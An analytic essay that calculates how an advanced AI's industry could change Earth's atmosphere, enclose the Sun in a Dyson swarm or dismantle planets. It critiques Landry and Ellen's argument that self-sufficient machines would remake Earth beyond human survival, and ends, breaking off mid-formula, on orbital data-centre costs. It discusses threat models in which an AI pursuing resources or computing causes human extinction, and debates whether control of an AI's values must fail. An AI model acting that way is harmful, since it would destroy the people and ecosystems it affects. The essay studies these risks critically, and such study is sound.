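People need air with enough oxygen, little poison and a bearable temperature. Machines can do without most of that. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, points out in *The Control Problem* that computer chips don't need oxygen and can withstand higher and lower pressures than people can. An AI might therefore remove the air, or let its industry change what the air contains. Removing the air would take an enormous amount of energy, but changing it takes very little, and humanity is already doing so by accident.

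### Throwing the air into space

The atmosphere has a mass of 5.15 × 10¹⁸ kg, about ten tonnes for every square metre of Earth's surface. Gas leaves Earth for good only if it moves at about 11.2 kilometres a second, and giving one kilogram that speed takes

½ v² = ½ × (11,180 m/s)² ≈ 62.5 million joules

Removing all the air would therefore take 3.2 × 10²⁶ joules, even with perfect machinery. Earth absorbs that much energy from the Sun in 85 years. An industry on the ground that used 10 PW, enough to wreck the climate through waste heat alone, would have to devote all of that power to removing the air for 1,000 years. But the Sun emits that much energy in less than a second, so an AI that had enclosed the Sun would have enough even if its machines wasted 99% of it.

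The sea would make a complete vacuum harder to reach. As the pressure fell, water would boil off and partly replace the missing air, until ice covered the surface. The ocean has about 270 times the mass of the air. Throwing the ocean into space as well would take as much energy as Earth absorbs from sunlight in 23,000 years, or as the Sun emits in about four minutes.

An AI might want to remove the air so that its solar panels get more light. Sunlight averages 341 W/m² above the atmosphere but 185 W/m² on land. Without air or clouds, Binder's thin solar film could produce about 11 PW if it covered all land, instead of 6 PW. The extra 5 PW would take 2,000 years to add up to the energy used to remove the air.

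Air also slows rockets, but overcoming drag takes only a few percent of a rocket's propellant. Since launching a kilogram of air into space takes as much energy as launching a kilogram of cargo, an AI would have to launch some 30 times the atmosphere's mass in cargo before removing the air saved energy. Only an AI that was dismantling the planet would launch that much. Reducing greenhouse gases to chill the planet would be an equally roundabout way to cool computers.

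### The air as raw material

*The Anthropocene by the Numbers* (2021) notes that nearly 80% of the air is nitrogen, which fertiliser makers already turn into ammonia. They take about 150 million tonnes a year, and at that rate the nitrogen would last 26 million years.

Carbon is scarcer, with about 900 billion tonnes in the air, almost all in carbon dioxide. *Diamondoid Bacteria Nanobots*, a critical look at the idea of microscopic machines that copy themselves, quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky imagined them using sunlight and "atmospheric CHON" (carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen). Freitas, in his 2000 paper on ecophagy, expected shortages of other elements to slow airborne machines greatly, though he noted that at least one nanomachine design is more than 91% CHON by weight.

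If such machines existed, and building a kilogram of them took 100 million joules, as Freitas assumed elsewhere in that paper, 6 PW of power could turn all the air's carbon into machines in about six months. Plants would die sooner, because most crops stop growing once carbon dioxide falls from today's level of about 430 parts per million to around 150, a drop of about two thirds. The planet would also cool sharply as the greenhouse effect weakened. The ocean would release some of its dissolved carbon dioxide, which would slow both the loss of plants and the cooling.

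Ordinary industry would have little reason to extract carbon from the air. It would have to process nearly six tonnes of air to get one kilogram of carbon, while coal is mostly carbon. Binder's 6 PW solar power system needs 22 billion tonnes of carbon in total, equal to about 2.5% of the carbon in the air.

### What machines would lose, and what they could do instead

Air is useful to machines because it carries heat away from data centres. Without air, data centres could cool themselves only by radiating heat. A perfect radiator facing empty sky sheds 580 W/m² at 45 °C, the temperature at which coolant enters NVIDIA's newest racks, so a 100-megawatt site would need at least 17 hectares of radiators.

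Air also burns up most meteoroids and stops most cosmic rays, which can flip bits in computer memory. On the Moon, which has almost no atmosphere, the radiation dose at the surface is about 200 times Earth's. Fossil fuels need oxygen to burn, and the batteries in Binder's minimal solar design release their stored energy by reacting iron with oxygen from the air.

Rust and fire are the best reasons for an AI to want less oxygen. Corrosion causes damage worth about 3% of world output each year, by a common estimate. But paint, a zinc coating or a sealed box can protect a machine from corrosion.

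Chip factories already carry silicon wafers between tools in closed pods, which they often flush with nitrogen. Their most advanced printing machines work in a near vacuum, while the staff outside breathe ordinary filtered air. In 2018 Microsoft filled a steel cylinder with 864 servers and dry nitrogen and lowered it to the seabed off Orkney. Over two years, the servers failed about an eighth as often as similar ones on land. The engineers suspected that the nitrogen and the absence of people bumping into things had helped. Microsoft has since dropped the project, and most data centres still use filtered air, which suggests that corrosion costs them little.

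Sealing machines off from the air would take little energy, even on a planetary scale. If 10 PW of computing occupied halls five metres high over an area the size of Canada, filling the halls with nitrogen would use one part in 65,000 of the atmosphere's nitrogen. Separating it from oxygen would take less energy than the industry uses in an hour and a half, and making a steel roof one millimetre thick would take a little over a day's worth. Removing the atmosphere would take a thousand years' worth, so an AI confined to Earth would have no sensible reason to do it.

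An AI could remove only the oxygen by exposing freshly ground rock that reacts with it, as iron does when it rusts. With basalt, a common dark volcanic rock, this would mean digging up and grinding about 10¹⁷ tonnes, enough to cover all land to a depth of more than 200 metres. If grinding took as much energy per tonne as fine grinding in mines does now, the total would equal the sunlight Earth absorbs in a few years. This would be far more work than building roofs.

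### Burning carbon to grow faster

An AI in a hurry would have a much better reason to change the air, because burning fossil fuels would let its economy grow faster. Binder calculates that an economy using present methods and fossil fuels can double every seven months, compared with 17 months for one that runs on present-day solar farms. If power use grew from 20 TW at the faster rate, and fossil fuels supplied all of it, the world's known reserves would last about three and a half years, by which time power use would have reached 1.2 PW. The larger deposits that geologists count as resources would last less than two more years, if machines could extract them fast enough.

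Binder's table puts the carbon in reserves at about 1 trillion tonnes and in resources at 7.5 trillion or more. Each doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by about 3 K, so

warming = 3 K × log₂ (C / 280)

where C is the concentration in parts per million and 280 is the level before industry. The ocean and land now absorb about half of what people emit. They would absorb a smaller share if machines burned everything within a few years, so the table gives both cases.

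| Carbon burned | Carbon dioxide if half stays in the air | Eventual warming | Carbon dioxide if all stays | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tonnes | 670 ppm | 3.7 K | 900 ppm | 5.1 K |
| 7.5 trillion tonnes | 2,200 ppm | 8.9 K | 4,000 ppm | 11.5 K |

These temperatures are relative to pre-industrial levels and don't include the machines' waste heat. The lower row is a rougher estimate, because a doubling may cause more warming in a hotter climate. Even the warming in the upper row would badly damage farming and many ecosystems, and the warming in the lower row exceeds the 6 K at which Balbi and Lingam expect ecosystems to collapse. The ocean would delay much of the warming by a decade or more.

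People could still breathe this air. The usual workplace limit for carbon dioxide is 5,000 parts per million over an eight-hour day, though no one knows the effects of breathing 4,000 parts per million for a lifetime. Burning all 7.5 trillion tonnes would use up about 2% of the oxygen, which would feel much like moving to a place 200 metres higher.

Killing every plant would starve anyone who depended on crops long before they ran short of oxygen. The decay of all living things and the organic matter in soil would use up less than 1% of the oxygen in the air, and reactions with rocks and volcanic gases would take millions of years to use up the rest.

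How much carbon an indifferent AI burned would depend on what other power sources it had. Reaching 1.2 PW with present-day solar farms would take it about five years longer than with fossil fuels. If it could make Binder's solar film, which doubles every 16 days, it would reach 1.2 PW in just over three months, and using coal would only slow it down. The AI might still release other greenhouse gases. Aluminium smelters and chip factories give off fluorinated gases, some of which trap thousands of times as much heat per kilogram as carbon dioxide. Rocket exhaust would add to the pollution if the AI's industry sent much of its output to space.

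### How microbes changed the air

Living things have altered the atmosphere far more than this without planning to. For roughly the first half of Earth's history, the air held almost no oxygen. Then cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water, began to release oxygen as waste. During the Great Oxidation Event, between about 2.4 and 2.1 billion years ago, atmospheric oxygen rose from less than a hundred-thousandth of today's level to perhaps a hundredth or more.

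Oxygen poisons many microbes that evolved without it, so they probably died out across much of the surface, though their descendants still live in mud, deep rock and animals' guts. The oxygen also removed methane, a greenhouse gas, from the air, which may have helped cause severe ice ages.

The change was slow because iron in seawater and gases from volcanoes kept absorbing the oxygen, possibly for hundreds of millions of years. Machines could work much faster. An industry that used 10 PW to split water could double the oxygen in today's air in about 70 years, though machines have little use for more of it. Oxygen was also a byproduct for cyanobacteria, which split water to get a plentiful supply of the hydrogen they needed to grow, not to poison their rivals. The precedent shows that a useful process can transform a planet through its waste, but not that the waste will make the planet more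 comfortable for whatever produces it.

### Landry and Ellen's argument

Forrest Landry, a philosopher whom Ellen calls his mentor, argues that self-sufficient machines would eventually remake Earth even if their designers had given them good values. Landry and Ellen call this process substrate-needs convergence, the substrate being the physical material a machine or organism is made of. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts introducing the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from such an AI is not to build it.

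Bostrom argues that an AI would seek resources because they help with its goals. Ellen instead treats an advanced AI as a changing population of parts. Parts wear out, so the AI has to run the mines, chemical plants and factories that make replacements. New code and hardware introduce variation. Variants that happen to affect their surroundings in ways that get more of them built or keep them running longer become more common, whether or not anyone intended it. Since machines and organisms need different conditions, the environment gradually moves outside the range that people can survive.

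Ellen argues that even a well-meaning AI could not stop this, because its sensors and models can track only a tiny share of the physical effects its parts have on the world. More monitoring would add more parts, with side effects of their own. Error correction may even make things worse, by removing the harmful variants it can detect and leaving the others to spread.

Landry estimates that this selection would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. Ellen attributes the speed partly to how quickly factories can replace hardware and computers can copy code. He also cites a "terraforming gap", meaning that present-day Earth is much further from what machines need than from what living things need. These are reasons to expect selection among machines to outpace biological evolution, but the 500-year figure doesn't follow from them.

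The argument is weakest where it infers that the whole planet would come to have the conditions machines need. Silicon melts at 1,414 °C, and factories melt it in furnaces near people working in ordinary clothes. Ellen concedes that machines can control temperature and pressure locally, but calls this misleading because they would need innumerable other conditions as well. He asks readers to imagine mines, chemical plants and factories, but walls and pipes can contain those conditions there too.

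Selection should also favour local solutions. A machine that removed oxygen from the atmosphere would use its own energy to help every machine on Earth equally, so it would fall behind its competitors. If it sealed its own case against oxygen instead, it would keep the whole benefit. The same reasoning favours pollution, because a factory that doesn't clean up its waste keeps the savings and shares the harm with everyone else. Landry and Ellen therefore have a stronger argument that competing machines would pollute the air than that they would change it to suit themselves.

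A comment on *On the Possibility of Impossibility of AGI Long Term Safety*, a lay summary of Landry's work, distinguishes machines from life by their metabolism. Machines get their energy in other ways and build themselves from a different "alphabet" of atoms. This somewhat reduces competition for the air, because iron, copper, silicon and aluminium come from rock. Plastics, which make up most of Binder's solar film, are an exception.

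### Whether control must fail

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* breaks the argument into nine steps. The fifth is that preserving its values would take an AI more control than any system can have. The post describes proving this as beyond its scope, and several commenters, including defenders of the theory, call this step the main crux. When one reader asked for a link to the proof, the reply was a long explanation of why the argument takes time to convey, with no proof.

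The post illustrates the problem with two physical systems. Gas molecules move chaotically, but their motions average out, so the pressure in a tank is predictable. When three bodies orbit one another, tiny errors in measuring their positions grow until any forecast fails. Landry and Ellen's argument depends on the world resembling the three bodies, but the air is more like the tank of gas. Keeping it breathable means watching a few bulk quantities, such as oxygen and carbon dioxide, which instruments already measure well and which change over years or longer. A regulator could notice rising carbon dioxide without tracing every side effect of every chip.

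Another commenter on the same post accepts that some errors are inevitable but doubts that small ones must build up until the system fails, since people already run some systems with very low failure rates. The post compares runaway machine parts to cancer cells that escape the immune system. However, whales don't seem to get more cancer than people, though they have far more cells and live as long or longer, so a larger system can evolve stronger defences.

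A critic commenting on *The Convergent Dynamic We Missed*, Ellen's shorter version of the argument, lists ways an AI that cared about people could escape the problem. The critic's objection holds if any one of them works. The AI could have many copies of itself check one another and switch off any that had become corrupted. It could run most of its industry on other planets, or rebuild itself from biological materials. If nothing else worked, it could shut itself down.

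Ellen replies that checks that catch a flipped bit don't catch vaguer faults, such as harmful interactions across a network of factories. He also says that proposals that begin with an aligned AI assume what they need to prove, because selection would erode its values. That would be a good answer if he had established the fifth step, but he hasn't, so the critic may reasonably suppose that an AI could keep its values long enough to move its factories.

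Ellen's worry is more serious if no single system is in charge. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, tells several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction but no one person or machine is the cause. If thousands of automated companies competed, each could measure the rising carbon dioxide and still gain by burning more coal.

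## Blocking the Sun or taking the planet apart

Industry on Earth can't release more than a few tens of petawatts without overheating the planet, while the Sun gives off 380 billion petawatts. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that a growing civilisation would eventually surround its star to collect all of the star's energy. He wanted astronomers to look for the heat from such civilisations, and he wrote that he was not predicting the future of our Solar System.

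A Dyson sphere, as Dyson meant it, is a swarm of separate objects, each in its own orbit. The solid shell often shown in science fiction wouldn't work, because a shell can't orbit and would have to hold itself up against the Sun's gravity. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, calculates that this would take a material about a billion times stiffer than the strongest one known.

A swarm would need constant steering. *Ground to Dust* (2025) estimates that the collectors of a complete swarm would destroy one another within about a year if they moved on random orbits. *Dust to Dust* (2026) describes how fragments from each collision would smash more collectors until only dust remained. An AI could probably prevent this while it tended the swarm, since each collector would have plenty of power to correct its course.

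### Building a swarm from Mercury

The best-known construction plan, from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), is to take Mercury apart, because it is close to the Sun and rich in iron. Automated machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels would power mass drivers, electromagnetic launchers that throw material into space. Other machines would turn the material into thin mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells, which would beam power back to Mercury so the machines could launch the next batch faster.

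Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch and that a tenth of the delivered energy goes into lifting material. They also assume that half of Mercury is usable and each batch takes five years to process and put in place. On these assumptions, Mercury is gone in 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years. The finished swarm weighs 3.9 kg per square metre, the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

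The five-year wait takes up nearly all of that time. A square metre of collector at Mercury's distance receives about 9,000 watts, of which 300 go into lifting material. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes 9 million joules, and each new square metre requires 7.8 kg of the planet's material. In less than three days, a collector can therefore launch enough material to copy itself. During a five-year wait it launches enough for about 670 copies, so one square kilometre of collectors can grow into a complete swarm in six rounds.

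The same arithmetic gives a total of about eight years if each batch takes one year to process, and about a century if each takes 20 years. Launcher efficiency matters much less. If each launch took ten times as much energy, the project would take only about 15 years longer.

The plan's calculation includes energy but not factories. To keep up, the refineries, launchers and robots would also have to multiply 670-fold every five years, doubling about every six months. That is slightly faster than the seven months Binder calculates for an automated economy using present methods on Earth. With the nine-month doubling time he gets after adding construction delays, the 55 doublings would take 41 years. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, likewise expects a factory on the Moon, Mercury, Mars or an asteroid to need about 50 doublings to reach this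 scale.

Heat is a harder problem. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that near the end of the plan, a large fraction of the Sun's output would go to one small planet. If all of the Sun's output became heat there, Mercury's surface would have to reach 97,000 K to radiate it away, and no launcher could survive anything close to that. If the machines gave off as much heat as the energy they put into lifting, Mercury would need about 850 years to radiate that heat at 2,000 K, where rock melts, and more than 13,000 years at 1,000 K.

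However, a swarm needs much less than half of Mercury. Wright calculates that sunlight's pressure would overcome the Sun's gravity only on sheets lighter than 0.8 grams per square metre. At 10 grams per square metre, about the weight of the film in existing solar sails, a complete swarm at Mercury's distance would use 0.13% of the planet, though equipment for converting and beaming the power would add to this. Radiating at 1,000 K, Mercury could shed the heat from lifting that much in under 30 years. So the objection rules out removing Mercury in a few decades, but an AI might still enclose the Sun in that time.

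### Earth outside the swarm

A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would put Earth in permanent darkness. Plants would die within weeks, as they would under a sheet of solar panels. Most of the dimming would come late, because an exponentially growing swarm blocks little sunlight until its last few doublings.

Earth would not necessarily freeze, because computers turn the energy they use into heat, and the swarm has to get rid of that heat. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) shows that a full sphere in balance gives off as much power as its star, and that its temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of its radius. At Mercury's distance it would be about 630 K, too cool to glow visibly. Earth would receive nearly as much power as it does now, but all of it as infrared. Soares and many other writers assume that Earth would freeze, while Yudkowsky more carefully writes of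 a gap that would let through "non-infrared light".

Earth's temperature under this infrared is hard to predict. The air lets most sunlight through but would absorb much of the swarm's infrared before it reached the ground, so the greenhouse effect would warm the surface less. With no greenhouse effect, a planet that absorbed everything would average about 278 K (5 °C), which is colder than the last ice age but far from frozen solid. But Earth reflects 30% of sunlight and much less infrared, so it could end up warmer than today if enough of the heat reached the ground.

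A deep freeze requires the swarm to store the energy it collects or send it elsewhere. By Wright's formula, a perfect swarm at Mercury's distance could turn about 95% of sunlight into useful work. If it beamed all of that out of the Solar System, Earth would receive 5% of the power it receives now and average about 133 K (−140 °C). The oceans would freeze over, but the air would remain a gas. If the swarm also pointed its waste heat away from Earth, the surface would cool towards 36 K, the temperature that heat from the planet's interior can maintain, and the air would freeze too.

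Few uses would take all that energy away for long. Wright notes that stored energy would soon exceed what any structure could hold, unless the swarm turned it into matter, such as antimatter fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would launch probes to every galaxy within reach, which would take at most six hours of the Sun's energy with their lightest probes. An AI that used the swarm for computing would radiate heat for as long as it computed.

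### A gap for Earth

The swarm would lose about one part in two billion of its power by letting Earth's share of sunlight through. Whether an AI would accept even that loss depends on its goals.

A plain hole would give up more sunlight than this, because the Sun is much wider than Earth. For the whole solar disc to be visible from Earth, a hole at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 km across. It would let out about 14 millionths of the Sun's light, most of which would miss Earth. Collectors farther out could catch the stray light and bring the loss back down. The hole would also have to stay lined up with Earth as both moved around the Sun.

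A gap alone would not keep Earth livable either. The planet would get its normal sunlight through the gap, plus about as much power in infrared from the rest of the swarm. If Earth absorbed all of that infrared on top of the sunlight it absorbs now, it would take in about 580 W/m², roughly twice the limit at which a runaway greenhouse begins. The AI would also have to turn its radiators away from Earth, or put up a screen, tiny compared with the swarm, that lets visible light through and reflects infrared.

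### Earth inside the swarm

An AI could instead build its swarm beyond Earth's orbit. It might have a reason to, because a larger swarm is colder, and colder computers can do more with each joule. Earth would keep its sunlight, but the inner side of the swarm would radiate heat toward Earth from every part of the sky.

In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) calculated how surrounding the Sun with solar panels would affect Earth. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, he found that a complete swarm outside Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 K. Smaller spheres inside the orbit would either run too hot for the panels or change the sunlight reaching Earth too much.

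The energy-balance formula gives similar results. If a complete swarm is black on both sides and lies R times as far from the Sun as Earth does, each square metre of Earth receives an extra 1,361/R² watts. Earth absorbs 239 W/m² now, so

(T / 288)⁴ = 1 + 5.7 / R²

| Distance of a complete swarm from the Sun | Extra heat on Earth | Warming by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times Earth's | 945 W/m² | 141 K |
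| 2.13 times (asteroid belt) | 300 W/m² | 65 K |
| 5.2 times (Jupiter) | 50 W/m² | 14 K |
| 12 times (beyond Saturn) | 9 W/m² | 3 K |

The swarms in the first three rows would probably cause a runaway greenhouse effect, so the real warming would be much greater than listed. With ordinary feedbacks, a swarm would have to be about as far from the Sun as Uranus to keep the warming to 3 K.

Peters proposes a partial swarm as a compromise. It would cover 22% of a sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun and warm Earth by less than 3 K. It would collect 4% of the Sun's power, about 780 billion times what humanity uses now. The warming seems to stay this low because the panels' black outer layer sheds their heat away from the Sun. If the panels radiated equally from both faces, Earth would warm by about 8 K even without feedbacks.

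pv magazine reports Peters's conclusion as being that a sphere beyond Earth's orbit would not endanger life. That can be true only of a partial swarm or one very far out. Peters himself writes that such a structure would require systems to control the planet's temperature.

His partial swarm would also take 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, which is 40% of Mercury's mass and more than 50 times the mass of the asteroid belt. Mercury is mostly iron and couldn't supply that much silicon, so the AI would need a larger rocky planet or much thinner panels.

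### What it takes to dismantle a planet

A planet's gravitational binding energy is the least energy that could separate all its material and carry the pieces far apart. For a ball of even density with mass M and radius R, it is

U = (3/5) G M² / R

where G is the gravitational constant. Earth's dense core raises its binding energy a little above this, to about 2.5 × 10³² joules. The Sun gives off that much in about a week, but Earth would take 66 million years to absorb it as sunlight. Only an AI that had already built most of a swarm could consider taking Earth apart.

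| Source of matter | Mass (kg) | Binding energy (J) | Energy per kilogram (million J) | Time for the Sun to emit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 10²⁶ | 0.04 | a quarter of a second |
| Moon | 7.3 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.7 | 5 minutes |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 5.5 | 79 minutes |
| Mars | 6.4 × 10²³ | 4.9 × 10³⁰ | 7.6 | 3.6 hours |
| Venus | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10³² | 32 | 5 days |
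| Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10³² | 42 | 7.6 days |
| Jupiter | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 × 10³⁶ | 1,400 | 200 years |
| Sun | 2.0 × 10³⁰ | 3.6 × 10⁴¹ | 180,000 | 30 million years |

Dyson rounded up the energy for Jupiter and got 800 years. The figure for the Sun comes from Wright's estimate that the Sun's output could pull it apart in about 30 million years.

The work would take much longer than the times in the last column, because a planet's surface has to shed the waste heat. If launchers on Earth gave off a joule of heat for every joule they put into lifting, and the ground stayed at 2,000 K, removing the planet would take about 17,000 years. If the launchers wasted only 1% of their energy, it would take under 200 years.

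*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* considers ways around the limit. Satellites could fly low and catch material that machines had thrown a few hundred metres up, so that much of the heat would end up in orbit. An AI with a finished swarm could shine all the Sun's light on one side of Mercury, which would spin the planet apart in about a decade. Both ideas are rough sketches, and the second couldn't help build the swarm.

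### Where Earth comes in the order

Earth takes more energy per kilogram to take apart than any other rocky planet. Asteroids have a lot of surface for their mass, so they shed heat easily, but the sunlight reaching them is only about a fiftieth as strong as at Mercury. Together they contain enough material for a complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun if the swarm weighs 10 grams per square metre, but not if it weighs the 3.9 kg per square metre that Armstrong and Sandberg assume.

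The Sun holds far more matter than everything else in the Solar System combined. Only a little over 1% of it is heavier than helium, but that is still more than 4,000 times the mass of Earth. An AI might heat patches of the Sun's surface so that more gas streamed off, then gather the gas with magnetic fields. Lifting each kilogram would take about 190 billion joules, 3,000 times as much as lifting it from Earth's surface. Because nearly all of the gas is hydrogen and helium, getting a kilogram of heavier elements from the Sun would take more than 200,000 times as much energy as lifting a kilogram of rock from Earth.

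Mining the Sun makes more sense for fuel, because fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases about 3,000 times the energy needed to lift it out. But Jupiter also has plenty of hydrogen, and lifting it from there takes only a hundredth as much energy. Solar mining would not threaten Earth soon. Removing 1% of the Sun's mass would dim it by a few percent, but lifting that much would use the Sun's entire output for more than 300,000 years.

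An AI that wanted only power could therefore leave Earth intact, but one that wanted as much computing as possible might not, because a swarm's computing depends on its size. Wright shows that for computers at the Landauer limit, doubling the rate of computing takes 16 times as much collecting and radiating area. Halving the heat per operation requires halving the temperature, and a surface at half the temperature radiates a sixteenth as much heat.

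A swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, weighing 10 grams per square metre, would need slightly more material than the asteroid belt contains. Doubling its computing would take more than half the Moon's mass, and doubling it again would take slightly more than the mass of Mars. A third doubling would take about as much matter as the four rocky planets contain, half of it in Earth. The giant planets contain more, but most of it is hydrogen and helium.

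An AI might take Earth apart earlier if factories were already there and too hard to move. Even then, people would be in danger long before the planet got noticeably smaller. If launchers lost as much energy to heat as they put into lifting, exporting 6 trillion tonnes of rock a year would release 12 PW of heat, enough to start a runaway greenhouse by the lower estimate. That would remove about a billionth of the planet's mass each year.

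## What today's evidence says about computing in orbit

No industry can yet enclose the Sun, but companies have begun to test, on a small scale, the claim that computing is cheaper in space. They plan to build orbital data centres, which are satellites that carry AI chips, power them with sunlight and release their heat through radiators. In early 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years.

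SpaceX wants to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year. That is a hundred-thousandth of 10 petawatts, so these projects would not overheat anything, but they show what it costs to put computers in space.

### One gigawatt for five years

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) compares the cost of building and running one gigawatt of computing for five years on Earth and in orbit. The chips and servers cost $25.6 billion in every case, so the last column shows the costs that depend on location.

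| Site | Launch cost per kg | Total ($ billion) | Total without computing hardware ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, own solar farm with gas backup | none | 36.8 | 11.2 |
| Earth, power from the grid | none | 37.6 | 12.0 |
| Earth, solar farm and batteries only | none | 42.5 | 16.9 |
| Orbit, conservative case | $250 | 48.2 | 22.6 |
| Orbit, middle case | $100 | 35.0 | 9.4 |
| Orbit, optimistic case | $50 | 30.3 | 4.7 |

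Computing in orbit costs 31% more than at the cheapest site on Earth in the conservative case, 5% less in the middle case and 18% less in the optimistic one. The two cheaper cases also assume lighter servers, so cheap launches alone wouldn't produce the full saving.

All three orbital cases assume launch prices far below those of May 2026, when launching a kilogram cost about $1,500. Forethought's estimates of how many launches a gigawatt needs imply that the satellites would weigh about 40 kg per kilowatt, or 40,000 tonnes per gigawatt. At $1,500 per kilogram, launching them would cost $60 billion. By the same method, the total cost would be around $120 billion, about three times the cost on Earth.

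### Where Starship stands

Everything in the model therefore depends on Starship, SpaceX's new two-stage rocket. Forethought assumes that a Starship costs $90 million to build and works out the cost of a launch from the number of times each stage flies:

cost per kg = (build cost ÷ number of flights + cost of operating each flight) ÷ payload

| Flights per booster | Flights per upper stage | Cost per launch ($ million) | Payload (tonnes) | Cost per kg |
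|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95 | 200 | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | 41 | 180 | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 150 | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | 7.6 | 150 | $51 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.9 | 150 | $19 |

Propellant and ground work set a floor of about $13. SpaceX, which also owns the AI company xAI, would pay these costs for its own satellites. Other customers pay more. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) uses a public price for a Falcon 9, SpaceX's current rocket, that works out to about $3,400 per kilogram.

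Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026 and released satellites there, as Wall reported in *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time* (2026). On the next flight, in mid-November, SpaceX caught a returning upper stage with the arms of its launch tower on its first attempt. The booster ran low on fuel and came down in the Gulf of Mexico. Wall notes in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (2026) that SpaceX has reflown boosters twice but has not yet shown that it can refly either stage quickly.

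So Starship's record does not yet support even the $228 figure in the table, which requires ten flights from each booster. Falcon 9 boosters typically fly about 15 times, but they return from much lower speeds than an upper stage does. The upper stage's heat shield has to survive more than 1,400 °C without expensive repairs, and catching the stage doesn't show how much work it will need before it can fly again.

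The number of launches matters as much as their cost. SpaceX has approval or clearance for about 145 Starship launches a year. If satellites weigh 40 kg per kilowatt, those launches could carry about half a gigawatt of computing a year. In the IEA's projections, data centres on Earth add an average of about 10 gigawatts of demand a year. Musk is aiming for 10,000 launches a year by 2030, which could carry 100 gigawatts only if the satellites weighed no more than 15 kg per kilowatt.

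In Forethought's slow scenario, SpaceX masters rapid rocket reuse in mid-2030 and launches about 4 gigawatts of computing in 2031. In its fast scenario, SpaceX masters reuse by 2027, and up to 100 gigawatts are running in orbit by the end of 2030. The fast scenario began with Starship deploying SpaceX's new Starlink V3 internet satellites in 2026, which has now happened. Forethought thinks orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, but could take much or even most of the new capacity built in the 2030s.

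### Sunlight without nights

A satellite can follow the line between day and night around the planet and stay in sunlight 95% of the time. A solar panel in that orbit produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. Sunlight above the air is about a third stronger than midday sun on the ground, and a ground panel's output averages only about 30% of its peak.

The bigger saving comes from doing without batteries. Forethought estimates that a solar farm able to supply one kilowatt day and night costs $20,307, and batteries account for 69% of this. With a gas turbine for dark spells, the cost falls to $5,590. Panels like those on Starlink satellites would cost $1,198 for the same steady kilowatt and weigh 17.6 kg, so launch costs would match the solar and gas plant when

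$1,198 + 17.6 × (launch cost per kg) = $5,590

which gives $250 per kilogram. But this comparison charges the ground plant's full cost to five years of use, although solar farms last much longer. If the plant lasted ten years, half its cost would belong to each five-year period, and space power would break even at about $90 per kilogram. The totals for a whole data centre are fairer to Earth, because they spread the cost of buildings and power plants there over 20 years.

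### Getting rid of the heat

A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, so people often assume that the radiators would have to be impossibly large. The Stefan–Boltzmann law shows otherwise. For a flat panel that radiates from both faces,

heat shed per m² = 2 ε σ T⁴ − heat absorbed

where ε, the panel's efficiency as a radiator, is 0.92 for a suitable white paint. At 40 °C, or 313 K, the first term is about 1,000 watts. Sunlight and Earth's own infrared add back roughly 185 watts, which leaves about 815. A satellite with 100 kilowatts of computing, about as much as one modern rack of AI servers, would therefore need some 120 m² of radiator, a square 11 metres on a side. Its solar panels would be about four times as large.

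Forethought gets a slightly higher figure, 866 watts, because it wrongly assumes that white paint reflects infrared as well as it reflects sunlight. The error hardly affects the conclusion. Weight is a bigger uncertainty, since nobody has flown radiators as light as the model's. Those on the International Space Station shed only about 13 watts per kilogram, while the model assumes 175 to 360. Very heavy radiators would add $3.5 billion to the cost of a gigawatt at a launch price of $100 per kilogram, making orbit more expensive than Earth in the middle case.

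Computers in low orbit would still heat Earth. Solar cells that are 20% efficient absorb nearly five watts of sunlight for each watt of electricity they produce, and all of that energy leaves the satellite as infrared. At this height, about a quarter of the infrared from an upright panel reaches the planet. Each watt of computing would therefore send Earth about 1.2 watts, mostly from sunlight that would otherwise have missed it. Ground panels on pale sand add the same amount. The air would absorb much of the satellite's infrared high up, so the surface would warm less than if the heat were released on the ground. An AI that wanted to avoid heating Earth would still do better to compute farther away. From geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, less than 1% of the infrared would reach the planet.

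### Chips that nobody can replace

Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training one of its AI models on a cluster of 16,384 chips. Technicians replace broken parts on Earth, but a chip that fails in orbit stays broken, and its panels and radiators go unused. Forethought assumes that 9% of the chips fail each year, which leaves 38% dead after five years. It adds 38% to the cost of launch and of everything else except the chips.

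This is probably a little harsh, because most of the chips work for most of the five years. Turyshev gives a formula for the extra cost per unit of computing delivered:

penalty = λT / (1 − e^(−λT))

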